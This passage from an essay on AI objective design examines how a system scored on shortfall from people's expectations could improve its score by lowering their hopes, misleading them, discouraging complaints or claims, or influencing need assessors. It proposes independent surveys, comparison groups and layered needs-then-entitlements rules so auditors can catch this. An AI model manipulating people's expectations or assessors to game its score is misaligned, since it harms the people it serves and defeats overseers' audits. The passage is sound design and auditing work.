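Carroll and colleagues propose allowing the system to influence people only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every standard those people might come to hold. Among the policies that pass this test, the system picks one that it can't improve by one standard without making it worse by another.

This is easier to satisfy for a shortfall than for Bob's ratings. Whatever Chi expects, a higher outcome never increases her shortfall. If inaction would leave her at 50, an option that gives her more than 50 would be acceptable whether she came to expect 60, 80 or 100.

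The test becomes much stricter in a group if it has to hold for each stakeholder separately. Suppose inaction leaves Ana at 80, Ben at 30 and Chi at 50. Ana expects 85, so Q fails because it gives her 75 and increases her shortfall. R and S give her even less, so they fail too. Apart from inaction, only P passes, and it leaves Ben at 30. The test was supposed to avoid choosing between standards, but it lets Ana block any option that gives her less than the status quo.

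Even one person's standards can conflict if they measure different things, such as income and free time. *Constructive Alignment* predicts that the test would then often favor inaction. Carroll and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest that if no useful action passes the test, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

The last objective in the comparison treats one standard as correct and applies it throughout. Measuring shortfall from entitlements or needs works this way. It requires a moral judgment that the other methods are meant to avoid. The system may still change people's own standards as a side effect, but changing what they hope for no longer directly improves its score.

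### Finding out what moved

Whichever objective a designer chooses, an auditor should be able to see whether a smaller shortfall came from better outcomes. This requires separate records of u and r. For someone below the reference point both before and after,

change in shortfall = change in r − change in u.

If Chi's shortfall falls from 20 to 5 while her outcome stays at 60, the change in shortfall is −15 and the change in outcome is zero. Her reference point must therefore have fallen by 15, from 80 to 65. The same improvement can have very different causes:

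| Outcome | Expectation | Shortfall | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 75 | 80 to 80 | 20 to 5 | Chi got 15 points more |
| 60 to 60 | 80 to 65 | 20 to 5 | Chi expected 15 points less |
| 60 to 55 | 80 to 60 | 20 to 5 | Chi got 5 points less and expected 20 points less |

A system that stored only the shortfall would record the same success in each row. Auditors should apply the formula to each person separately, because Ana may have the largest shortfall in a group before the change and Chi may have it afterwards. If someone rises above the reference point, the shortfall stops at zero and the formula no longer holds, but the two records still show what changed.

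The formula doesn't show why r fell. Chi's expectation may have dropped because the system misled her or because her employer abandoned its expansion. The formula also doesn't apply to satisfaction ratings, since they don't reliably follow the gap between outcomes and expectations.

The system shouldn't run the survey of people's expectations, because it could choose questions that lower them. A statistics office or an ombudsman could run it instead, before the system makes any announcement, and withhold individual answers so that the system couldn't use the survey to learn who is easiest to discourage. If the answers were used only for auditing, people would have less reason to exaggerate.

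The survey should ask both what people think will happen and what they think ought to happen. In James's experiment, bad news about services lowered only people's predictions, so a widening gap between the two answers may be a sign of resignation.

Inferring expectations from people's requests would be a poor substitute. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. If Chi asks only about small flats after months of seeing nothing else, her request isn't independent evidence of what she wants. The paper adds that such patterns can develop even when both the user and the system have reasonable goals, so an auditor who looks only for intent to manipulate could miss them.

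### People the system hasn't reached

Even with an independent survey, auditors need a comparison group to separate the system's influence from other causes of changes in people's expectations. Suppose average expectations fall from 80 to 65 among people who receive the system's messages, and from 80 to 76 among people who don't. If people were assigned to the groups at random, the messages probably account for about 11 points of the 15-point drop.

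Such comparisons are possible even for services that people already use. *Constructive Alignment* cites a randomised study in which people stopped using Facebook before the 2018 US election. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The study measured the effect of stopping after years of use, which may differ from the effect of never starting.

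Withholding a clinic or a benefit from a comparison group would usually be wrong. The auditors could instead give both groups the same service but send one of them only plain notices written by staff. This would measure the effect of the system's messages but not of the options it offers, which would need a separate experiment.

People in the two groups may also talk to each other. If Chi tells a friend in the comparison group about the gloomy forecast, the friend's expectation falls too, and the difference between the groups understates the system's influence. Assigning whole towns to one group or the other would reduce this problem, but would require more participants.

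Averages can hide influence that affects only a few people, like the vulnerable 2% of simulated users in the experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues. If a system lowered the expectations of 2% of people by 20 points each, the average would fall by only 0.4 points. If individual changes in expectations had a standard deviation of 15 points, auditors would need about 22,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They may do better to look for unusually large falls and ask those people what the system told them.

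### Needs first, then entitlements

A designer can reduce the reward for lowering expectations by leaving them out of the score. One layered rule would work as follows:

1. Choose the options with the smallest largest shortfall from needs.
2. If several options tie, choose among them the one with the smallest largest shortfall from entitlements.
3. Use expectations to plan how to carry out the decision and to check for mistakes, but not to rank options.

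In the shared example, only S meets all needs, so the first step settles the choice.

| | Ana | Ben | Chi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome under S | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| Compared with need | +30 | 0 | 0 |
| Compared with entitlement | +10 | −15 | −5 |
| Compared with status quo | −10 | +15 | +5 |
| Compared with expectation | −15 | +15 | −25 |

S's total outcome is 5 points lower than Q's. S also takes 10 points from Ana and leaves Chi 25 short of what she expects. S is hardest to justify against R, which would bring Ben to 55, only 5 below his entitlement. The layered rule rejects R because it would leave Chi 5 points short of her need, so Ben loses 10 points for Chi to gain 5.

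Entitlements don't affect the choice here because the first step leaves only one option. If another option gave Ana 65, Ben 50 and Chi 55, it would also meet every need. Its largest shortfall from entitlements would be 10, compared with 15 under S, so the second step would select it.

Because the order is strict, a small change in one person's need threshold can change which option is selected. If an assessor decides that Chi needs only 50, R also meets every need, and the second step selects it. Ben then gets 55 instead of 45, while Ana loses 10 points and Chi loses 5. The recorded shortfall from entitlements falls from 15 to 10, so the system could gain by influencing the assessor. Allowing small shortfalls from needs doesn't solve this, because a tolerance of 5 points has the same effect as lowering everyone's threshold by 5.

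The designer therefore has to protect the first two layers from the system. A body that doesn't depend on the system's reports could set the thresholds and check them against actual harm. Courts or an appeals body could decide disputed claims. The system should also count a claim even if the person never makes it, because otherwise the system could gain by persuading Ben not to apply.

Expectations are still useful as information. Chi's expectation of 80 shows that S will disrupt her plans, so the system should warn her before she signs a lease. Ben's expectation of 30 is well below his entitlement of 60, which suggests that he doesn't know about the benefit. Under the layered rule, his ignorance is a reason to contact him, whereas a rule based on expectations would make it a reason to leave him at 30.

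Expectations can still affect the score indirectly. Suppose a developer tests two versions of the system and keeps the one that receives fewer complaints. If one version discourages people from complaining, the developer may choose it even though neither version has a formula that rewards low expectations. The developer should therefore also compare the versions by people's outcomes, needs and entitlements, and investigate any fall in complaints that better outcomes don't explain.
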